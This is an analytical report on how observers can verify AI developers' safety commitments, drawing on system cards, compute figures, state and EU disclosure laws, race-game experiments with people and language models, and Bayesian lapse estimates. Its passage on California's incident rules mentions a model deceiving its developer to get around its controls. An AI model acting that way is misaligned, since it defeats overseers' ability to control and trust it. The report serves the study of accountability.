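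Staffing is hard to interpret because people leave for better pay as well as out of protest, and a large team may have no power to delay a release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only Google and Inflection, out of 16 companies, had publicly shown that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or authority. Counting hires with a background in safety can also mislead, because they bring expertise into a company but don't show that it is testing its models more thoroughly. For example, by November 2026, one contributor to a Carnegie Endowment report on verifying developers' claims had moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers had moved to OpenAI.

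### Signals that the developer produces itself

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. An observer can easily check whether it appeared before the release, on the same day or weeks later, and can record which tests have disappeared since the previous card. It is harder to establish whether the developer followed its own rules. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). The group answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The claim is only an allegation, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published both its rules and information to compare with them.

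Developers rarely have to disclose how long testing took. California, for example, doesn't require release reports to include it. A short test may be enough if the model closely resembles an earlier one, and a long test may be useless if the testers had poor access. METR's 2026 review of the pace of Anthropic's AI development, though not a pre-release test, gives an idea of how long careful outside work can take. It used about 11 weeks of company data and staff interviews to answer a few questions. A developer that cuts testers' time from weeks to three days should have to explain why.

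Figures on resources can look more precise than they are. Anthropic reported that safety work received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and 12% of the part directed by AI agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

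Anthropic's policy doesn't promise safety a particular share of its computing power, so nobody can say whether 6% was enough to keep a promise. GovAI had suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. A second figure, measured the same way, would be more useful than the first, provided Anthropic also gave its total computing power. If the total doubled while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, the computing power used for safety would still have risen by a third.

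Archived policies rank last because they are promises, and the higher-ranked signals are needed to check whether the developer kept them. Observers still need archived policies to date revisions, such as Anthropic's of 24 February 2026, and should save their own copies. Software that monitors web pages can do this automatically, though it will also react to cosmetic edits.

### How sixteen companies scored on their White House promises

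Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to score companies on such evidence. They examined all 16 companies that had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

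The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. The researchers considered evidence up to 31 December 2024, and for indicators about a particular model, they assessed each company's flagship. They collected key documents by hand, used the AI search service Perplexity to find more, and checked what it returned.

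Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had had the least time to satisfy the indicators.

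| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The lowest average score has two values because Wang and colleagues report Palantir's score inconsistently. Palantir scores 0% for the security of its model weights in the paper's introduction, but 100% in the table of results. Because the average covers 16 companies, this changes it by about six points, which accounts for the whole difference. Weight security has the lowest average with either score.

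A company could score zero and still have kept a commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish any. Some companies, for example, may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The highest average, for marking audio and image content, is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks. The average among the eight that did make them was 84%.

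Companies also earned points under the rubric for helpful steps even when their other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The scores are best read as a measure of how much companies had shown in public, since a company could raise its score by publishing more without making anything safer.

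### Why one score cannot show a change

Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their study can't show whether OpenAI's 83% was higher or lower than before. It also can't show whether the White House promises had any effect, since nobody had scored the same practices before July 2023.

Anyone who repeats the study should keep the same companies, indicators and rules of evidence, and choose a new cut-off date in advance. The search method matters too, because a better search tool would find more documents and raise scores even if the companies had done nothing new. Wang and colleagues published their search scripts, sources and reasons for each score, which makes a repeat feasible. The Ranking Digital Rights project, which has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015, is a precedent.

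The new scorers should also score the 2024 evidence again, without seeing the original results. The first two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about seven per company, before they discussed them. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so a modest fall in a company's score between editions could come entirely from a stricter scorer. Rescoring the old evidence would show how much of the fall came from stricter scoring.

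A total score can also hide a change. If a company starts reporting its models' limitations but stops using outside red teamers, its score stays the same, although the second change matters much more to a rival that depends on the red teamers' tests. Comparing individual indicators would reveal both changes.

### What developers must publish, and when

California, New York and the European Union have made some disclosures compulsory, or close to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the idea behind California's SB 53, which is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get powers to verify what they say. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

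| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, as a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it, "in detail", and comply with it | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
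| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Same as California | Give updates to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them, with a changelog |
| At a model's release | Publish risk assessments in summary, their results and the extent of outside evaluation | Same as California | Give the AI Office a report on the model |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate text copies most of this and lets the attorney general seek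 penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The 30-day rule makes revisions hard to date, because a developer can change its framework, act on the new version, and lawfully publish it four weeks later. During those weeks, its conduct may not match the only version outsiders have. That mismatch would count as "abandoned", even though the developer met the legal deadline. Observers therefore need to know both when each revision took effect and when it became public. Neither state's law defines a "material" change, so developers must judge for themselves which edits they have to publish.

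The laws may also cover fewer models than people expect. Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The legal total includes the computing power used on an earlier model that the developer has modified, so Kaplan's figures aren't enough to determine which models qualify. But some of Anthropic's system cards may be voluntary, in which case Anthropic could stop publishing them without breaking these laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

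Incident reports have a similar gap. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the California act, an incident that injures nobody and causes no more than $1 billion of damage counts only if a model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe by doing so. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

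Even the reports that developers must make are mostly unavailable to the public. California exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal use, and employees' whistleblower reports from its public records law. Anonymised summaries of the incidents and employee reports are due each year from January 2027, but they may be too general to connect with a particular commitment. An observer who sees no incident reports therefore can't infer that there were no incidents.

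ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, but the law still helps because it forces a developer to commit to a dated text and gives officials a reason to act when a tip contradicts that text.

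The EU's arrangement gives the regulator more information and the public less. GovAI notes that the Code's safety chapter spells out what the relevant parts of the AI Act require. A developer may publish only a summary of its framework, or nothing, so European officials could see a change that rivals and watchdogs can't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on regulating frontier AI but still disagree about definitions and scope. So a disclosure made in one place may have no equivalent elsewhere.

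These rules could change soon. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from giving developers new duties on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Observers should note which rules applied at the time of the conduct they are judging.

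### Two policies at one company

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two can change at different times. A developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law and justify any changes to it within 30 days. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic could weaken its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering either duty. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, because California's ban on false statements isn't limited to the compliance framework.

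A rival that tracks only the Responsible Scaling Policy could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a safeguard was no longer binding when Anthropic was still legally required to maintain it under the other document. The baseline should record each promise separately for each document and note any conflict between them.

### A dated evidence log

The log records conduct the way the baseline records promises, with one column for each piece of evidence. The three examples here use evidence from 2026.

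| Field | Anthropic's safety computing | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's August risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 13–20 July | July; exact dates to be confirmed | August |
| When outsiders learned of it | By 18 September | By 24 July | November |
| Promise it bears on | None; no promised share | OpenAI's security promises; exact clause to be added | Regular Risk Reports |
| Type of signal | Resources | Unnamed sources | Outside review |
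| What the source shows | 6% of AI research computing went to safety | OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice | The public version understated acceleration |
| Where the information began | Anthropic | Reuters' sources; the attorneys general repeat them | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Who could withhold or alter it | Anthropic | OpenAI and the sources | Anthropic, through redactions |
| Other explanations | An unusual week; a broad definition of safety | The sources may be wrong or know only part of the story | Anthropic may have had good reasons for redacting |
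| Effect on the finding | None yet | Unfavourable if confirmed | Report published, but less reliable than it looked |
| Rules in force | No duty to publish the figure | SB 53, but outside its incident rules | SB 53 |
| Saved copy | File name and date saved | File name and date saved | File name and date saved |
| Next check | Next published figure | OpenAI's reply to the letter | Next Risk Report |

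Observers should also log checks that find no change. If someone checks a policy every Monday for a year and it changes once, anyone estimating how often the developer changes its policies will need the records from the other 51 weeks. Observers should add corrections as new dated entries and keep the old ones, so that readers can see what an observer knew when reaching a conclusion.

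## Modelling a developer as a player who may switch strategy

A dated log shows what a developer did, but not necessarily why. A developer that cuts corners may have given up on its promise, or it may be following the same rule as before and responding to a rival that cut corners first. An observer needs to know which, because a developer that is only responding to a rival will probably return to its old conduct when the rival does. Game theorists study this problem with a simplified model of a race between AI developers. The model leaves out a great deal, but anyone using it has to state exactly what has changed.

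### A race between two developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced the race game in *To regulate or not*. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of it for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round of this version, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points that depend on both choices.

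| Player's own choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers come from a market worth 4 points a round, which the players share in proportion to their speed. A Safe player also loses 1 point to its precautions. Against an Unsafe rival, it gets 4 × 1 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 points and is left with 0.6. Within a single round, Unsafe scores higher whatever the rival does.

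The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, there is a 20% chance after each round that it ends, so the average race has nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they tie. But a winner, or a player who ties, also risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings:

setback risk = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ total rounds)

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A player who loses the race faces no setback risk at all.

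Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. Developer A starts Safe and then copies what developer B did in the previous round. B cuts corners in rounds 2 and 3.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
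| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The developers tie with 57 points each. Both played Unsafe in two of the five rounds, so each has a 24% chance of losing everything and expected earnings of about 43 points. If both had played Safe in every round, each would have had 55 points and no risk.

B would have done better to keep playing Unsafe from round 2 to the end. It would have won by half a step and earned 109.4 points, with a 48% chance of losing them. Its average payoff would have been 56.9 points, slightly more than it would get from mutual restraint. A would have finished with 7.6 points.

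A player's best choice over a whole race can depend on what it expects from its rival. Suppose each player in an average race with a 60% maximum risk must pick Safe or Unsafe at the start and stick to it. Against a Safe rival, Safe earns 59 points and Unsafe earns an expected 48.6. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe earns only 5.4 and Unsafe earns 27.2. Each player therefore does best by matching its rival, so a developer that wrongly believes its rival has become careless has a reason to become careless too. At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe earns more against either kind of rival, so the developer's beliefs about its rival don't change its best choice.

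### Four strategies

A strategy is a rule that says how a player acts given what has happened so far. Fernández Domingos and Han use four:

- **Always Safe** plays Safe in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** plays Unsafe in every round.
- **Conditionally Safe** starts with Safe, then copies the rival's previous action.
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** starts with Unsafe, then copies the rival's previous action.

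Developer A in the example was Conditionally Safe. Game theorists call this rule tit for tat, and people often seem to use something like it in repeated games. Han and colleagues left out the version that starts with Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han included it because a player's first choice helped predict its later ones, and many of their participants started with Unsafe and then responded to their rival.

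Always Safe becomes easy to exploit once players can use conditional strategies. A Conditionally Antisocial Safe player who meets an Always Safe rival plays Unsafe once, copies the rival's Safe play from then on, and wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum risk, the one Unsafe round carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback, and the prize for winning is 100 points.

At a maximum risk of 90%, Conditionally Safe is the only one of the four strategies that is a best reply to itself, because a Conditionally Safe player loses to an Unsafe rival by half a step and so never faces the setback. Real developers can't count on this, since an AI accident could also harm the company in second place.

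Two conditional players can also look erratic even though neither has changed strategy. If Conditionally Safe meets Conditionally Antisocial Safe, one plays Safe, Unsafe, Safe, Unsafe until the race ends, while the other does the opposite each round. Someone who watched only one of them might report a change of policy every round.

### When a new action is not a new strategy

When a Conditionally Safe player turns Unsafe after a rival does, it is still following the same strategy, and it will play Safe again one round after the rival does. A player switches strategy when it replaces the rule it uses to choose its actions. A developer that has switched to Always Unsafe will keep cutting corners however careful its rival becomes.

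The two can produce identical records for a while. In the table below, the rival cuts corners once, in round 2.

| Round | Rival | Developer that is still Conditionally Safe | Developer that switches to Always Unsafe in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

After three rounds, nobody could distinguish the developers by their actions, no matter how carefully they had kept the log. They can be distinguished in round 4 because the rival played Safe in round 3, and a Conditionally Safe developer would copy that move.

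If the rival had stayed Unsafe from round 2 onwards, the developers would have looked the same for the rest of the race, so more observations would not have helped tell them apart. It helps to observe a developer after the rival has returned to restraint, when a developer that was only retaliating no longer has a reason to continue. An evidence log should therefore record the main rivals' recent actions, as far as the developer could have known about them at the time.

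A developer can also switch strategy without changing its actions. Suppose an Always Safe developer becomes Conditionally Safe while its rival is playing Safe. The developer keeps playing Safe, and the switch shows in its actions only if the rival stops playing Safe. Published policies are useful here because a developer may announce its new rule before the rule affects its actions.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 looks like a switch of this kind. Version 2.2 of the policy was roughly Conditionally Safe because it included an exception for dangerous rivals. If Anthropic had used that exception, its safeguards would have weakened without a change in strategy. Instead, it replaced the rule and kept its existing safeguards.

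The model fits real developers only roughly. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it "might" lower its safeguards, whereas a Conditionally Safe player always copies its rival. Developers also make mistakes, and outsiders sometimes misread what they do. A usable model therefore needs probabilities instead of fixed rules.

### The switching model

The model has three parts. The first is a hidden state, the strategy the developer is really following. The simplest version has two states, committed to the promise and not committed. The second part is the probability of leaving each state in a given period, and the third is the probability of each action in each state.

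The numbers in this example are invented, and each period is a quarter of a year.

| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving this state each quarter | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of an Unsafe action if the rival was last Safe | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of an Unsafe action if the rival was last Unsafe | 60% | 80% |

A committed developer in this example has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of staying committed for a year. On average, it stays committed for 20 quarters, or five years, and an uncommitted developer stays uncommitted for 10 quarters. Over the long run, the developer is committed about two-thirds of the time.

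The bottom two rows show how actions differ from strategies. When its rival has been careful, an uncommitted developer is 14 times as likely to choose an Unsafe action as a committed one (70% against 5%). When its rival has just cut corners, it is only 1.3 times as likely (80% against 60%). An Unsafe action is therefore much stronger evidence of a switch when the rival has been careful. Calculating the probability of each state from a series of actions takes a further step.

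An observer has to decide which real actions count as Unsafe. The baseline helps because each entry already specifies the observation that would show a breach. A developer may be committed to one promise and not to another, so the model works better when applied to one promise at a time than to a company's general attitude to safety.

The choice of switching probabilities can also determine the conclusion in advance. If an observer sets the chance of leaving the uncommitted state to zero, no later restraint can count as evidence that the developer has returned to its promise. If the chance of leaving the committed state is zero, a developer that starts out committed can never abandon its promise in the model, so the observer has to treat every lapse as an accident or a reaction to a rival.

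The least realistic assumption is probably that the chance of leaving a state is the same every quarter. Developers have more reason to drop a promise when it is about to delay an important model. An observer could assume a higher probability at those times, but each refinement adds another number to estimate, and by December 2026 even the longest record, Anthropic's, covered only about 13 quarters, which is too few to estimate many numbers.

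### Reputation when a player's type can change

Economists have studied a similar problem with governments that promise not to seize people's property. In *Public trust and government betrayal*, Phelan (2006) models households that decide in each period whether to produce goods. The government then takes either a fixed tax or everything. A trustworthy government takes only the tax, while an opportunistic one can choose. Households can't see the government's type, which may change without their knowledge.

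Earlier models usually assumed that a government's type never changed. In those models, households never trust a government again after one confiscation, because only an opportunistic government would confiscate. In Phelan's model, trust falls sharply after a confiscation, but it can recover because there is always some chance that a trustworthy government has since taken over.

The table applies Phelan's formulas to illustrative numbers. In each period, an opportunistic government has a 10% chance of becoming trustworthy, and a trustworthy one has a 5% chance of becoming opportunistic. Households are willing to produce as long as the risk of confiscation is at most 40%.

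| Periods of good behaviour since the last betrayal | Households' belief that the government is trustworthy | Chance that an opportunistic government betrays them now | Overall chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 44% | 40% |
| 1 | 24% | 53% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| 3 | 73% | 100% | 27% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 100% | 5% |

The second row follows from the first if the government does not confiscate. A trustworthy government was certain not to confiscate, while an opportunistic one had a 56% chance of not doing so. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the government was trustworthy rises from 10% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.56), or about 17%. Allowing for a possible change of type before the next period raises it to 24%.

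Phelan shows why an opportunistic government behaves erratically while it is rebuilding trust. If such governments always confiscated, a single period of restraint would prove that a government was trustworthy. Some opportunists would then hold back, because it would be such an easy way to gain a good reputation. If they never confiscated, everyone would trust them, and one of them could seize everything without damaging its prospects. Neither pattern can last, so opportunists confiscate only some of the time. This result assumes that everyone's behaviour depends only on the current level of trust, and Phelan notes that other outcomes are possible without that assumption.

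The third column is the worrying one for anyone watching an AI developer. An opportunist becomes more likely to betray as trust grows, because there is more to take. The overall risk falls only because households become more confident that they aren't dealing with an opportunist. By analogy, several quiet quarters after a lapse are good evidence that a developer has recommitted, but a developer waiting for a more valuable opportunity would have behaved the same way.

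Unlike a developer in a race, the government in Phelan's model has no rival and changes type at random. Phelan also points out that the model doesn't capture how people sometimes lose trust before any betrayal, for example when they expect a government to run short of money. Observers may have similar reasons to worry about an AI developer that is falling behind or short of cash.

In *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, Wiseman (2006) models an established firm that switches between a tough type, which always fights new competitors, and a weak type, which prefers to accommodate them. The firm can sustain a reputation for toughness only if its type is persistent enough. Similarly, if an AI developer changed its strategy every few months, its record of keeping safety commitments last year should be weak evidence of its strategy today.

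A reputation may also fade if the player's type never changes. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) show in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, when others see a player's actions imperfectly, the player can't forever keep a reputation for behaviour that isn't credible. Phelan takes their work as a reason to build changing types into models of long-run reputation, since changing types keep renewing people's uncertainty. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, however, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) study a long-lived player who may be secretly replaced, and find that under certain conditions a reputation can keep its value whatever has happened before.

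A player can return to good conduct without having changed type. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), a player can rebuild its reputation after a betrayal because both types in the model mix good and bad actions. An observer who sees a developer behaving well again should therefore consider whether its type ever changed.

### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. The researchers paired participants and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. After every round, each player saw the other's choice, points, risk and progress. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

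The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing about how they played.

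The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One chart caption in the paper reverses the difference between this version and the 60% version.) They collected these data in a separate wave, in which 69% of participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other factors, so it is weak evidence that people responded to the level of risk.

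The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns the researchers had not predicted. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race had 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

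A different statistical model, which the researchers had registered in advance for the question about gambles, gave weaker evidence for an effect of the rival's last move (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). This model includes a separate typical rate of Unsafe play for each pair of players. Because the researchers matched people at random, a pair's shared rate may come partly from the players copying each other, in which case the model would understate the copying. The evidence that people respond to their rivals is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

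The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant when the regression included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In a simpler regression of all players together, being ahead was also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though that result wasn't significant at the usual level either.

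The researchers also tried to explain the results with an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to copy whichever of the four strategies earns more. When players copy success reliably, the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. Real people were much less consistent. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume so much randomness that a player comparing its strategy with one that earns 10 points more switches only 52.5% of the time. The model then reproduces the general pattern, but this is poor evidence that people were using those four strategies.

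### Language models that cut corners equally often for different reasons

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The team first reran the main regression on the original human data and got almost identical numbers, which confirms the calculation but adds no data from new participants.

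To find out what the players were responding to, the team trained a separate statistical predictor for each group to estimate whether a player would choose Unsafe. Each predictor used five facts: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. The team then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The table shows the results for people and four of the seven models.

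| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share of predictive weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

People and GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost equally often, but the rival's last move helped to predict only the people's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but its choices tracked the rival's last move about as closely as theirs did. An observer who compared only how often two developers cut corners could miss a difference in how they respond to a rival, and that difference would affect what each did if its rival became more careful.

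The comparison between people and GPT-5.4-nano is less secure than it looks in the table. For both, the predictor was right only slightly more often than a coin toss (54% and 53%, after adjusting for how common each choice was). The percentages in the last column are shares of the total predictive power, which was very small for these two. The evidence that people respond to their rivals comes mainly from the regressions.

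Claude Opus 5's 43% is misleading for a different reason. It played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy of the same model, so the rival did the same. The rival's last move predicted Opus 5's next choice very well, but only because both players were responding to the same level of risk. Real companies could easily produce the same pattern. If two developers relax their testing in the same month, one may be copying the other, or both may be reacting to a new competitor or a change in the law. It helps to know which developer moved first and what else happened that month.

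It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model's moves may therefore look sensible even when it has the state of the race wrong.

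### What the experiments leave out

Neither experiment let players publish, revise or break a safety commitment, so the results show at most how players respond to a rival's conduct. They can't show whether a public commitment would have made anyone more careful, or how a rival would respond if it changed.

The players also saw every action their rival took, which observers of real developers almost never do. Some versions of the game allow for secrecy. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) give each Unsafe action a chance of being found out, and a player who is found out earns nothing that round. With the payoffs used here, once that chance exceeds about 58%, playing Unsafe against a Safe rival earns less per round, on average, than playing Safe. This calculation leaves out the extra progress that playing Unsafe brings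 towards the prize, so the chance would have to be higher to deter a player who cared about winning.

The stakes were unrealistic too. One person with two minutes per decision and £2 to win is a poor model of a company with a board, investors, regulators and several competitors. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an accident with a frontier model could harm people who had no part in the race. Real developers might be more careful than the players, because they would face lawsuits and public anger, or less careful, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

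Neither experiment measured how often players switch strategy. The evolutionary model gives each simulated player one strategy for a whole race, and the regressions describe average responses, so a participant who changed rules halfway through would look inconsistent. The probabilities of leaving each state will have to come from judgement and the short records of actual developers.

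## Calculating how likely it is that a switch has occurred

An observer can use the switching model to calculate, from a developer's actions, the chance that it has lapsed (stopped being committed to its promise). The arithmetic takes about a minute per observation, but choosing the inputs is harder because nobody has measured how often a committed AI developer slips up.

### Predict, then update

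Suppose a developer has promised to publish a safety report with every major model. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer still committed to the promise misses the report on 10% of releases, through disorganization or a slipped deadline, and a lapsed one misses it on 60%. From one release to the next, 5% of committed developers lapse and 10% of lapsed ones return to keeping the promise. The observer initially puts the chance that the developer has lapsed at 10%.

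Each release takes two steps. The observer first predicts, by adjusting the old figure for any switch since the last release. Nine-tenths of the 10% chance of lapse remains, and 5% of the other 90% joins it:

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5%

The observer then sees what the developer did and applies Bayes' rule, which weights each state by how often it would lead to that action. If the report doesn't appear, the chance of lapse becomes:

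(0.135 × 0.60) ÷ (0.135 × 0.60 + 0.865 × 0.10) = 0.081 ÷ 0.1675, or about 48%

Suppose the developer misses the next report too. The prediction is 0.484 × 0.90 + 0.516 × 0.05, or about 46%, and the update is:

(0.461 × 0.60) ÷ (0.461 × 0.60 + 0.539 × 0.10), or about 84%

The developer then publishes its next five reports. The observer repeats the same steps but now uses the chances of publishing, which are 40% for a lapsed developer and 90% for a committed one.

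| Release | Safety report | Chance of lapse, predicted | Chance of lapse, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | 13.5% | 48% |
| 2 | Missed | 46% | 84% |
| 3 | Published | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | Published | 55% | 35% |
| 5 | Published | 35% | 19% |
| 6 | Published | 21% | 11% |
| 7 | Published | 14% | 7% |

A missed report multiplies the odds of a lapse by six (60% ÷ 10%), while a published report divides them by only 2.25 (90% ÷ 40%). So two misses raise suspicion quickly, but removing it takes five published reports. However many reports the developer publishes, the chance of a lapse stays above about 4%, because the developer might have lapsed since the last one. Even an endless run of misses raises the chance to no more than about 98%.

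The five published reports also change the estimate of whether the developer had lapsed earlier. After release 2, the chance that it had lapsed was 84%. Given the evidence through release 7, the chance that it had lapsed at release 2 is 49%. The later reports are evidence that the developer returned to its commitment, but also that it never lapsed and was unlucky twice. The record therefore doesn't support logging "lapsed, then returned" as fact.

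### How much the answer depends on the guesses

The next table changes one number at a time and gives the chance of lapse after the two misses.

| Change to the example | Chance of lapse after two misses |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Starting chance of lapse is 1% | 70% |
| Starting chance of lapse is 33% | 93% |
| Only 1% of committed developers lapse per release | 77% |
| Committed developers miss 30% of reports | 40% |

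People tend to argue about the starting probability, since it is the most obviously subjective input. Here it matters less than the miss rate of a committed developer. If that rate is 30%, a miss only doubles the odds of a lapse. The first one raises the chance from 13.5% to 24%, the prediction for the next release is 25%, and the second gives:

(0.252 × 0.60) ÷ (0.252 × 0.60 + 0.748 × 0.30), or about 40%

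So two observers could see the same two misses, agree on everything except how sloppy a well-meaning company is, and reach opposite conclusions.

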